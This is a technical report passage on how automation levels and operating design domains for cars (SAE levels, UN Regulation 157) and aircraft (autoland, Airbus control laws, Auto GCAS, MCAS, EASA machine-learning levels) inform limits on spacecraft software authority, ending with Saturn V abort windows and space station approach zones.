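SAE assigns levels to features because one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use. On one trip, someone might drive to the motorway, sit back in a traffic jam while remaining ready to take over, drive again when the traffic clears, and then get out and let the car park itself.

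SAE's scale does not assign a level to automatic emergency braking, because the system intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A launch abort system also intervenes briefly in an emergency, so the scale would be a poor fit for one of the spacecraft functions that most needs a level.

An SAE level, like a level on NASA's scale, specifies who is supposed to do each job, regardless of whether they can do it. The manufacturer sets the level according to how it intends the feature to work, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still its designated fallback, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises it on the road.

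SAE also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5, because they would make the division of roles unclear. It does not consider a higher level better or more sophisticated. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed routes behind barriers, but a Level 3 car that has to cope with mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build.

### Writing an operational design domain

An automation level has to be stated with its operational design domain (ODD), as the comparison with airport shuttles shows. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) used the term "driving mode" instead. SAE later dropped that term as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

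An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that a manufacturer designed a feature to work in. These may concern the weather, the place, the time of day, the traffic or the road. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle works only on a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Each feature has a single ODD, which may contain many conditions, and all of them must hold at once.

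ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts these conditions into three groups:

- **Scenery** covers the fixed surroundings, such as the type of road, its lanes and junctions, tunnels and roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions** include weather, dust or smoke, light and radio connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the other traffic and the vehicle's own motion, including its speed.

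Software needs conditions it can measure, so a condition such as "good weather" is of little use. The European Commission's (2021) working draft on automated urban shuttles listed limits that could be expressed as numbers: minimum visibility in fog; maximum rainfall, snowfall, standing water depth and wind speed; and minimum and maximum brightness and temperature.

### A Level 3 feature on the motorway

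The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies such limits to automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. These systems correspond to Level 3 because the driver must remain available to take over. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to it.

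The table below sorts its main limits into the groups of ISO 34503 and adds a row for conditions that fit none of them.

| Group | Limits in Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| Scenery | The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Roadworks or missing lane markings may require the driver to take over. |
| Environmental conditions | The weather must allow operation, but the manufacturer works out the limits. |
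| Dynamic elements | The car may travel at up to 130 km/h, or 60 km/h if it cannot change lanes to reach a safe stopping place. |
| Driver and equipment | The driver must be in the seat, belted and available. The data recorder must work, and the system must have passed its self-check. |

Manufacturers can set narrower limits. When Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under the regulation in December 2021, the feature worked only in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, on about 13,000 kilometres of German motorway.

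A list of separate limits can miss dangerous combinations. Driving at 50 km/h in fog may be acceptable, as may driving at 130 km/h on a clear day, but driving at 130 km/h in fog could be deadly. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to lower its maximum speed when the surroundings or sensor performance get worse. The car must always be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle.

A car braking at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), the hardest braking that the regulation does not class as an emergency manoeuvre, needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h. If fog reduces the range of its sensors to 60 metres, the car can travel at no more than about 88 km/h if it is to stop within that distance, and somewhat less once its reaction time is included. The software therefore recalculates the speed limit during the trip.

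The last row of the table matters because a feature can fail even in ideal road conditions if the person behind the wheel is unavailable. The system must check for signs of availability such as blinking, conscious head movements or use of the controls. It must issue a warning unless at least two signs have separately shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must ask the driver to take over. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the system asks them to take over.

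### Leaving the ODD

A car can leave its ODD gradually or only for a moment. In an example from SAE International, a Level 3 feature that needs clear lane markings reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It continues by using a digital map and following the car in front until the markings reappear. Later the markings disappear for longer, and the feature prompts the user to take over. The designer has to decide how long the feature should wait before prompting, because prompts at every gap would annoy the user and too long a wait would leave the feature driving on weak information.

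Under Regulation 157, the exit then follows a set order:

1. **Detection.** The system recognises that it can't continue. It may have known about the event in advance, as with a motorway exit, or have discovered it on the way, as with a load that has fallen off a lorry.
2. **Request.** It asks the driver to take over and shuts off any film or game on the car's own screens. For an unexpected event or a failure, it must do this as soon as it detects the problem.
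3. **Waiting.** It keeps driving and may slow down. It must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds.
4. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If the driver hasn't responded, the system starts to bring the car to a stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
5. **Standstill.** The system switches itself off, and the driver can't use it again until they have restarted the engine.

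For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. If the car keeps its speed $v$ during the waiting time $t$ and then brakes at a rate $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 130 km/h, if the system waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the car covers 361 metres before braking and another 163 metres while braking. The system must therefore make its request at least 524 metres before the exit, and the whole sequence takes 19 seconds. At 60 km/h, the sequence takes 201 metres and 14 seconds.

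An unexpected obstacle may be much closer than that, so the system cannot rely on the driver to avoid it. While waiting for the driver, the system remains responsible for preventing a collision and may brake as hard as the car allows. After a severe failure, it may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

Under SAE's definition of Level 3, a person provides the fallback and the car need not have any other. SAE recognises that a car may stop itself when its user fails to respond, but calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and places it outside the scale. UN Regulation 157 keeps the driver as the first fallback but requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond.

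### How quickly drivers take over

Experiments suggest that 10 seconds is enough for most drivers but not for all. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies, many of them in driving simulators. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had practised a takeover in the experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

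Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers, such as those before a planned motorway exit. They asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control from an automated driving feature, sometimes while reading and sometimes while monitoring the system. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds when they had been monitoring and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

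The slowest drivers may not have needed 26 seconds, since nothing in the experiment hurried them, and a driver who takes the wheel quickly may not yet understand the traffic. But if a designer allowed only the average time, a large share of drivers would still be taking over when it ran out. The compulsory stop in Regulation 157 covers these slower responses.

### A crash outside the intended conditions

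On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds earlier. The car was travelling at 69 miles per hour, and for almost 8 seconds before the impact it detected no hands on the wheel. Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked or swerved.

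Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for watching the road. Tesla had intended its steering feature for limited-access roads, but the driver could still switch Autopilot on along a highway that vehicles could cross from side roads and driveways.

In its 2020 report, the board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on automation. It found that Tesla also contributed to the crash by failing to restrict the system to the conditions the company had designed it for.

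SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 driving features to monitor their operational design domain (ODD) and to refuse to operate outside it. At Levels 1 and 2, its definitions leave the driver to judge when using the feature is appropriate. The ODD at those levels may be no more than a paragraph in the owner's manual, which the driver may not have read.

### Driving rules in 2026

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to one kind of feature. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Level 3 or above. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers driver assistance that EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, equates with SAE Level 2.

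The new rules require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must test it in simulation, on a track and on real roads. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must also monitor the system after sale and present a safety case, a documented argument that it can perform the whole driving task safely. Regulation 157 could prescribe waiting times and braking rates because it deals with one task on one type of road, but rules for every kind of automated vehicle have to rely more on each manufacturer's evidence.

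According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Members of the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. An official of the UN working party behind the proposal expected the rules to come into force in January 2027.

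China followed in August 2026 with a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard specifies when a system must begin a minimum-risk response and how to carry it out. The standard does not cover automated parking.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, some of which assume a human driver. On 26 June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in automated vehicles with no manual controls. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives as one reason that a passenger could press the pedal by accident and interfere with the system. The vehicle would still have to meet the same stopping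 distances, and its brakes could not depend solely on commands from outside. The agency also withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles that day.

### What carries over to spacecraft

Spacecraft designers can copy the practice of writing an envelope as a list of conditions that software can measure. For a tank vent, these might include the pressure, the phase of flight and whether anyone is outside the vehicle. The Delray Beach crash is a reason to have the software also enforce the list, since a busy crew may not remember it.

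The idea of an assigned fallback also applies to spacecraft. If a designer relies on an astronaut to take over a function, the design should specify how the software will detect whether the astronaut is available. Drivers are supposed to stay awake in their seats, but an astronaut may be in a scheduled sleep period or in another module.

Takeover times measured in cars are a poor guide to how fast a crew would respond. Astronauts train for years for their vehicle, and during a landing they are already strapped in and watching the displays, but they may face a fault that nobody has rehearsed. The wide spread in the driving results is more useful than the average, because designers need to plan for a slow response.

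The minimal risk condition is the hardest part to apply to spacecraft. A car can usually stop, and braking gives its driver more time. A spacecraft coasting in orbit has a rough equivalent in safe mode, although the crew still use air and power. During powered descent or ascent, a spacecraft has no stopped state to fall back on. A lander 300 metres above the Moon and descending at a constant 30 metres per second will reach the surface in 10 seconds, the same time that Regulation 157 makes a car wait before it starts to brake. Shutting down the engine would make the lander fall faster, and hovering uses propellant that it needs to land. Its fallback must be able to keep flying the lander, either to finish the landing or to abort and climb back to orbit.

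## Operating limits and automation authority in aviation

Aviation had written conditions for using automation long before carmakers had the term "operational design domain". A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers in June 1965. By December 1971, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had published criteria for letting an autopilot land an airliner in fog, including what should happen if part of the system failed during the descent.

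### Automatic landing

Category III approaches are flown in the worst visibility, when the crew may not see the runway until moments before touchdown. FAA (1971) therefore made automatic flight to touchdown the primary method. After any single failure, at any height, the aircraft had to be able to finish the landing safely or go around (abandon the approach and climb away).

An airline needs permission for each model of aircraft. The FAA's authorisation form lists the model's landing system, the system that steers it along the runway afterwards, the height and visibility limits, and any special equipment. If the chart for a runway sets a higher minimum, the airline must use it. Aircraft also have wind limits for automatic landing, often around 25 knots from ahead, 15 from the side and 10 from behind.

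Automatic landing also depends on the runway, because the autopilot uses radio beams from the ground and a radio altimeter that measures height above whatever is directly below. Uneven terrain just before the runway can make the altimeter's readings misleading. According to the FAA guidance reproduced in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, the agency checks runways for automatic landing only where it has published certain low-visibility procedures. Pilots must check for notices of faults in the ground equipment, tell controllers what they intend to do and be ready to disconnect the autopilot.

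The crew's response to a failure in a redundant part of the landing system depends on the *alert height*. They go around if the part fails above that height, but if it fails below, the aircraft lands using the remaining parts. *Category II and III ILS*, a chapter from a US Air Force flying manual, puts the alert height at 100 feet. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on the usual 3-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second, so at 100 feet it is roughly eight seconds from the ground.

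Continuing with less equipment is reasonable because the equipment has so little time left to fail. Suppose the remaining autopilot channel fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and the landing and roll along the runway take another 40 seconds. The chance of a second failure in that time is

$$\frac{40}{3600 \times 10{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about one in 900,000. A sudden climb close to the ground, in fog, has risks of its own. Higher up, the crew have time to go around, and continuing would expose the aircraft to a second failure for longer. The same fault therefore calls for opposite responses a few seconds apart, and engineers settled which one applies before the flight.

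### Airbus flight-control laws

On Airbus airliners since the A320 of 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers interpret those requests using a rule called a flight-control law. There are three main laws, and the aircraft steps down from one to the next as failures accumulate. Details vary by model, but on the A320 family the laws work broadly as follows.

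| Law | Effect of the sidestick | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The pilot requests a rate of roll or a change in the flight path. | The computers prevent a stall, excessive speed, extreme pitch or bank, and loads that could damage the structure. |
| Alternate | Pitch control works much as before, but roll control may be direct. | The load limit remains. The others disappear or become weaker corrections that the pilot can overpower. |
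| Direct | The control surfaces move in proportion to the stick. | None. The pilot must also trim the aircraft by hand. |

In normal law, the computer prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In NASA's "act" column, the human may stop the computer, but no level on that scale describes a computer that limits the human.

The computers can enforce a speed limit only if they have reliable speed data. When too many sensors fail or disagree, a protection could push the aircraft into danger, so the design removes it and leaves the judgement to the pilots.

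Reducing the automation's authority after a failure can make the crew's job harder, as it did on Air France Flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed probes at night over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law, which has no firm protection against a stall. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Withdrawing the protection was correct given the bad data, but it left a startled crew with an aircraft that was harder to fly when they also lacked a reliable speed reading.

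### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to American F-16 and F-35 fighters, takes control without the pilot's approval. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Some of the pilots are unconscious from hard turns, and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) lists others as disoriented, distracted, overloaded or fixated on a target.

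The software continually predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Details* explains how such a system then looks up the highest ground within a circle around each point on that path. The circles are wider where the aircraft's position is less certain. With $h_i$ for the predicted height at point $i$, $z_i$ for the highest ground there and $B$ for a safety buffer, the software acts if at any point

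$$h_i < z_i + B$$

With a 200-foot buffer over ground that rises to 1,300 feet, the software does not act if the predicted low point of the recovery is 1,520 feet. When that point falls to 1,490 feet, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. The buffer has to cover processing delay and errors in navigation, the terrain map and the prediction itself. A larger buffer makes the system act earlier, even when pilots are flying low on purpose.

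The designers ranked their requirements to deal with this conflict. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid the ground. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing when it is unclear whether intervening would help. This ranking puts the system's main purpose last because pilots who suffer repeated false recoveries will switch the system off and lose its protection entirely.

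Acting at the last instant also resolves most of the dispute over authority, because the software rarely conflicts with an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. The pilot has no time to approve or veto the recovery but can still override it. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, reports that pilots were adamant about keeping final authority when the system was being tested.

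The FAA project credits the F-16 system with many documented saves and reports no accidents of this kind since its introduction. In one case, shown in a video the US Air Force released in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn and the software pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites the F-35 programme office's forecast that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the service life of the F-35 fleet.

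Airbus's *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes an airliner autopilot function that flies the avoiding manoeuvre when another aircraft comes too close. Airbus says it automated the manoeuvre because crews sometimes react too strongly or in the wrong direction.

### Emergency autoland

Category III landing relies on an alert crew, whereas Garmin's Autoland, for light aircraft, is designed for emergencies in which nobody on board can fly. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start automatically if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lands and stops. A pilot who is fit to fly can disconnect it.

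Autoland's first use in an emergency came on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. The aircraft dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had added Autoland in February 2025. The aircraft was carrying two pilots and no passengers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), and both pilots stayed conscious. An early report, Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, had wrongly stated that the pilot was incapacitated.

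Garmin Autoland activated by itself after a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The pilots put on oxygen masks and, in difficult flying conditions, chose to monitor the system instead of disconnecting it. Nobody was hurt, and the operator praised the pilots' "exceptional judgment" in a statement quoted by Thurber (2025) in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

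The landing is good evidence that the system can fly a real aircraft to a runway in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the system can do so when the pilots are unable to fly, which is its purpose, because two qualified people were watching and could have intervened. The landing also shows that a system can take over from people who are still able to fly. The mistake did no harm here because the automatic flight was safe whether or not the pilots were fit, and they could end it at any time.

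### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It compensated for the effect of the aircraft's engines, which are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines add lift that pushes the nose up and makes the control column too easy to pull. The operating envelope allowed MCAS to act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high, but the software relied on a single sensor to measure that angle.

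The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its MCAS software used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, the software classified the aircraft as inside the MCAS operating envelope when it was not.

Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Boeing had raised this limit from 0.6 degrees during development. A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor still read high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again, with no limit on the number of repeats. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees further nose-down after four cycles. Pulling back on the column stops unwanted nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

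On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high, which caused the flight-control software MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew countered these movements more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

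Boeing had relied on the pilots as the fallback, assuming that they would recognise a runaway stabiliser within seconds, correct it with the trim switches and, if necessary, cut off electric power to the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects, which on the Lion Air flight included a vibrating control column, which warns of a stall, and disagreeing speed and altitude readings. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

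The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-off switches. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. Power to the stabiliser came back on, MCAS moved it again, and the aircraft dived. An override existed throughout, but the pilots had to work out which one they needed amid several alarms and use it before the forces grew too large.

The version of the 737 MAX's MCAS software that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and never moves the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column. The first change makes the software's authority depend on agreement between its sensors, as Airbus's laws do. The other two limit the harm it can cause if it activates in error.

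### EASA's levels for machine learning

MCAS followed fixed rules. Software that learns from data is harder to check because no engineer has written the rule it applies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a scheme for such software in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Human | Human |
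| 1B, cognitive assistance | Human, with the software's help in choosing | Human |
| 2A, cooperation | Human, or software under human direction | Software may act, with a division of tasks fixed in advance |
| 2B, collaboration | Human, or software under human direction | Software may act, with a division of tasks that can change in flight |
| 3A, advanced automation | Software | Software, with a human as safeguard |
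| 3B, advanced automation | Software | Software, unsupervised |

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for software that processes information without informing any decision.

At Level 2, the human keeps full oversight and can override the software at any time. Level 2 can cover both approval and veto, like NASA's grouping of its levels 3 to 5.

EASA distinguishes an *allocation scheme*, which contains every task the software may ever perform, from an *allocation pattern*, which contains the tasks currently assigned to it. For example, the scheme for software that manages altitude might give it access to only the flaps, thrust and autopilot. The pattern could then let it use all three during climb but only thrust during cruise. At Level 2B, only the pattern may change in flight.

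EASA also uses "operational design domain" (ODD) more narrowly than carmakers do. It calls the conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and reserves ODD for the component that contains the machine learning. The ODD refines the wider conditions in enough detail to guide the choice of training data. For a camera system that finds the runway, the operational domain might allow daylight landings in clear weather, while the ODD would also need to cover low sun, wet tarmac and worn paint, each of which changes the image. Engineers use the ODD first to judge whether the training data are complete, and later to monitor the data the component receives in flight.

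*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) objects that EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining these domains, and proposes a method. Such guidance matters because a condition missing from the ODD will probably also be missing from the training data and the tests.

The 2024 paper limits what EASA will accept at first. Components trained on labelled examples may not include items at aviation's two highest assurance levels, which apply where an error could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure. Components trained on unlabelled data face a stricter limit. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval.

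Binding rules were still some way off in late 2026. EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Comments on the first closed in March, but by 10 September EASA had neither responded to them nor published the second, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had meanwhile released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

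### Airliners with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA, examined whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots on duty. Under the manufacturers' proposed operating envelope, a solo period may begin only with the autopilot engaged, no serious failures, and no weather or airspace problem expected. If any of these conditions lapses, the pilot on duty must wake the other.

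The fallback is therefore a pilot who has just woken up. Research suggests that *sleep inertia*, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator trials, the woken pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants found this rule hard to follow, especially when the woken pilot was the captain. People also judge their own sleep inertia poorly, so asking woken pilots whether they are ready is not reliable.

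The trials did not show that sleep inertia worsened crew performance. They had few participants, though, and in the engine-fire scenario the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. Pilots who ended the solo period early in a developing medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited.

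A second pilot also catches mistakes. One participant, flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error was noticed only when the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could replace this checking for all tasks. Nor could any available device detect an incapacitated pilot as well as a colleague can. In one simulation, colleagues took about 90 seconds on average to detect incapacitation. A colleague can also notice sweating or odd behaviour and ask about it. Software that checks for illogical commands cannot detect incapacitation during a long cruise in which the pilot gives no commands.

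Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average and the solo period in the trials was two and a half hours.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker finding than that flying with one pilot awake is unsafe. The manufacturers had not supplied details of some planned systems, and EASA notes that the study used current cockpits as its reference. The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further, holding that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. EASA has left open the possibility of flying with one pilot awake, but wants new cockpit technology to be proven first in normal flights with two pilots.

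US experience with small jets offers some support for caution. In September 2026 the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these aircraft, flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of comparable Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. The FAA also found falsified records and improper training, so the lack of a second pilot may not explain the whole difference.

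### Borrowing from aviation without its flight hours

Several of these designs do not depend on how many aircraft are flying. A spacecraft designer can set a point in a docking or landing after which the spacecraft continues despite a failure, like the alert height in an aircraft landing. Software can give up authority when its sensors disagree, and designers can limit how far and how often it may act without human approval. The findings on sleep apply directly to astronauts. If a leak will become dangerous 20 minutes after the alarm, a crew member woken by the alarm may still be impaired when the decision is due, so a plan that relies on their approval is weak even if they reach the controls in time.

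Other parts of aviation's practice depend on operating experience that spacecraft do not have. A later FAA circular relaxed some of the early limits on automatic landing because "considerable experience" had shown them to be too strict. EASA can ask for years of data from two-pilot flights because airlines make so many of them. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 3 million hours in a year. A spacecraft making one ten-day flight a year would need 12,500 years to match that total.

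Large fleets also expose faults that analysis has missed, sometimes through fatal crashes. The 737 MAX had been in service for less than two years when regulators grounded it after a second crash. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 flights would soon appear in an airliner fleet, but could stay hidden throughout a spacecraft programme. It could also appear on the first flight, with no earlier incidents to warn the crew. Spacecraft designers therefore have less reason to relax a limit after a few successful missions, and more reason to ensure that the crew can survive software errors.

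## Defining the conditions in which spacecraft software may act alone

Engineers have few flights to learn from, so they have to build an operating envelope for spacecraft software mostly by analysis, one function at a time. For the function that isolates a leaking module, for example, they ask what harm would follow if the software closed a hatch that should have stayed open, or left open one that should have closed. They then list the facts that would change either answer. Each fact becomes a variable, and the envelope is the set of values for which they are willing to let the software act at the chosen level of autonomy.

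### The variables

Seven variables cover most functions, though few functions need all of them.

- Flight phase affects how long anyone has to respond and which responses are safe. Shutting down an engine usually does no harm to a vehicle that is about to coast, but it can be fatal during a landing.
- Position and speed matter whenever the vehicle could hit something. A thruster firing that is harmless 10 kilometres from a space station could cause a collision at 10 metres.
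- Vehicle health covers what has already failed. Software that switches to a spare pump needs to know whether the spare works.
- Consumables, such as air, propellant and battery charge, limit how long the crew can wait. With plenty of reserve air, a vehicle can feed a slow leak while the crew look for it.
- Crew location and fitness determine whom an action might hurt and who could stop it. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) points out that a robot working alone on the Moon risks only its own loss, whereas one near a habitat could injure astronauts. The same digging software may therefore need a lower level when somebody walks into its work area.
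- The communication link determines whether controllers can share in a decision, but a working link may still be too slow. In its flight manual for the Saturn V that launched Apollo 12, NASA (1969) warned that for many fast-developing failures the crew would have to abort before any light or voice call from the ground reached them.
- The quality of sensor data limits how far the software can trust its values for everything else. JAXA's *JERG-2-026*, a Japanese standard for spacecraft that service other spacecraft, takes the accuracy of orbit and attitude data into account in setting the size of the zone that a visitor must not enter by accident.

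Spacecraft engineers have limited software's authority by such variables since the 1960s, without calling the result an operational design domain.

### The Saturn V's automatic abort window

The Saturn V carried an emergency detection system that could start an abort without the crew's approval, but only during part of the ascent. NASA's flight manual lists three triggers: a structural break between the rocket's instrument unit and the spacecraft, two or more of the five first-stage engines falling below 90 per cent of rated thrust, or excessive rotation. The rocket could roll at up to 20 degrees per second before the system reacted, but the limit for pitch and yaw was only 4. The sensors were in groups of three, and two had to agree, so that one faulty sensor could not cause an unnecessary abort.

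The software could act alone from liftoff until about two minutes into the flight, according to the flight manual. NASA's *Launch escape subsystem* gives the limit as 100 seconds. The crew turned the automatic mode off with switches. As a backup, the rocket also turned it off just before the centre engine's scheduled shutdown at 135 seconds.

The planned shutdown of one engine is a good reason to end the window there. After that, a healthy rocket already had one engine off, so a single real failure would have satisfied the two-engine trigger. The danger of a rapid break-up was also falling as the air thinned. In the manual, aerodynamic load on the rocket is a cue to abort only between 50 seconds and two minutes after liftoff.

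Once the window closed, only people could start an abort. NASA required corroboration from the astronauts as well as from the sensors, so the astronauts needed two separate but related signs of trouble, such as a warning light and an odd reading on the attitude display. A request from the ground counted as one sign.

The window is the envelope, which defines when the software *may* abort, while the triggers define when it *should*. If the rocket pitched at 5 degrees per second a minute after liftoff, the software started an abort, but at 140 seconds the same motion only lit a lamp.

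Other programmes set this limit differently. *Evolution of Abort Management of Crewed Launch Vehicles* (Herbella, Mingee and Heinsheimer, 2011) describes a Mercury-Atlas abort system that stayed armed from liftoff until the rocket's last running engine, the sustainer, cut off. Its designers had reason to keep it armed that long, since only half of the Mercury-Atlas launches had succeeded by the time John Glenn flew on one in 1962. On Gemini, engineers sorted failures by how quickly they would endanger the crew, and used that to decide which would trigger an automatic abort and which to leave to the astronauts.

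### Approach zones and hold points

For a spacecraft approaching the International Space Station, authority depends more on position than on time. European and Japanese plans in the mid-1990s for uncrewed cargo craft led to the "approach ellipsoid", an imaginary boundary around the station. The Planetary Society's *International Space Station approach zones* gives its dimensions as 4 by 2 kilometres. A smaller keep-out sphere lies inside it.

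Lane (2015), in *From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come*, explains that the ellipsoid let each partner design its own route while giving everyone clear boundaries for judging safety. Corridors mark the space that engineers have analysed. Rendezvous trajectories must also stay safe for 24 hours, so controllers have a day to deal with a fault that interrupts the approach. This gives a coasting spacecraft something close to a car's minimal risk condition.

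Hold points divide the approach into stages. According to Spaceflight Now's *Dragon rendezvous profile*, SpaceX's early cargo capsule had one 250 metres below the station and others at 30 and 10 metres. At 250 metres, the capsule was still far enough away to leave room for a failed override, and the astronauts sent commands to check that they could make it hold or abort.

An enthusiast's guide, *How to dock and undock with the ISS*, describes go/no-go polls at 400 and 220 metres for a Dragon that docks by itself. The software flies each stretch, but people must approve the start of the next. In NASA's "act" column, steering within a stretch is at about level 6 and passing a hold point is at level 3. Bayt requires similar control beyond Earth orbit, where the crew must at least be able to order an uncrewed spacecraft manoeuvring close to theirs to hold, continue or break away.

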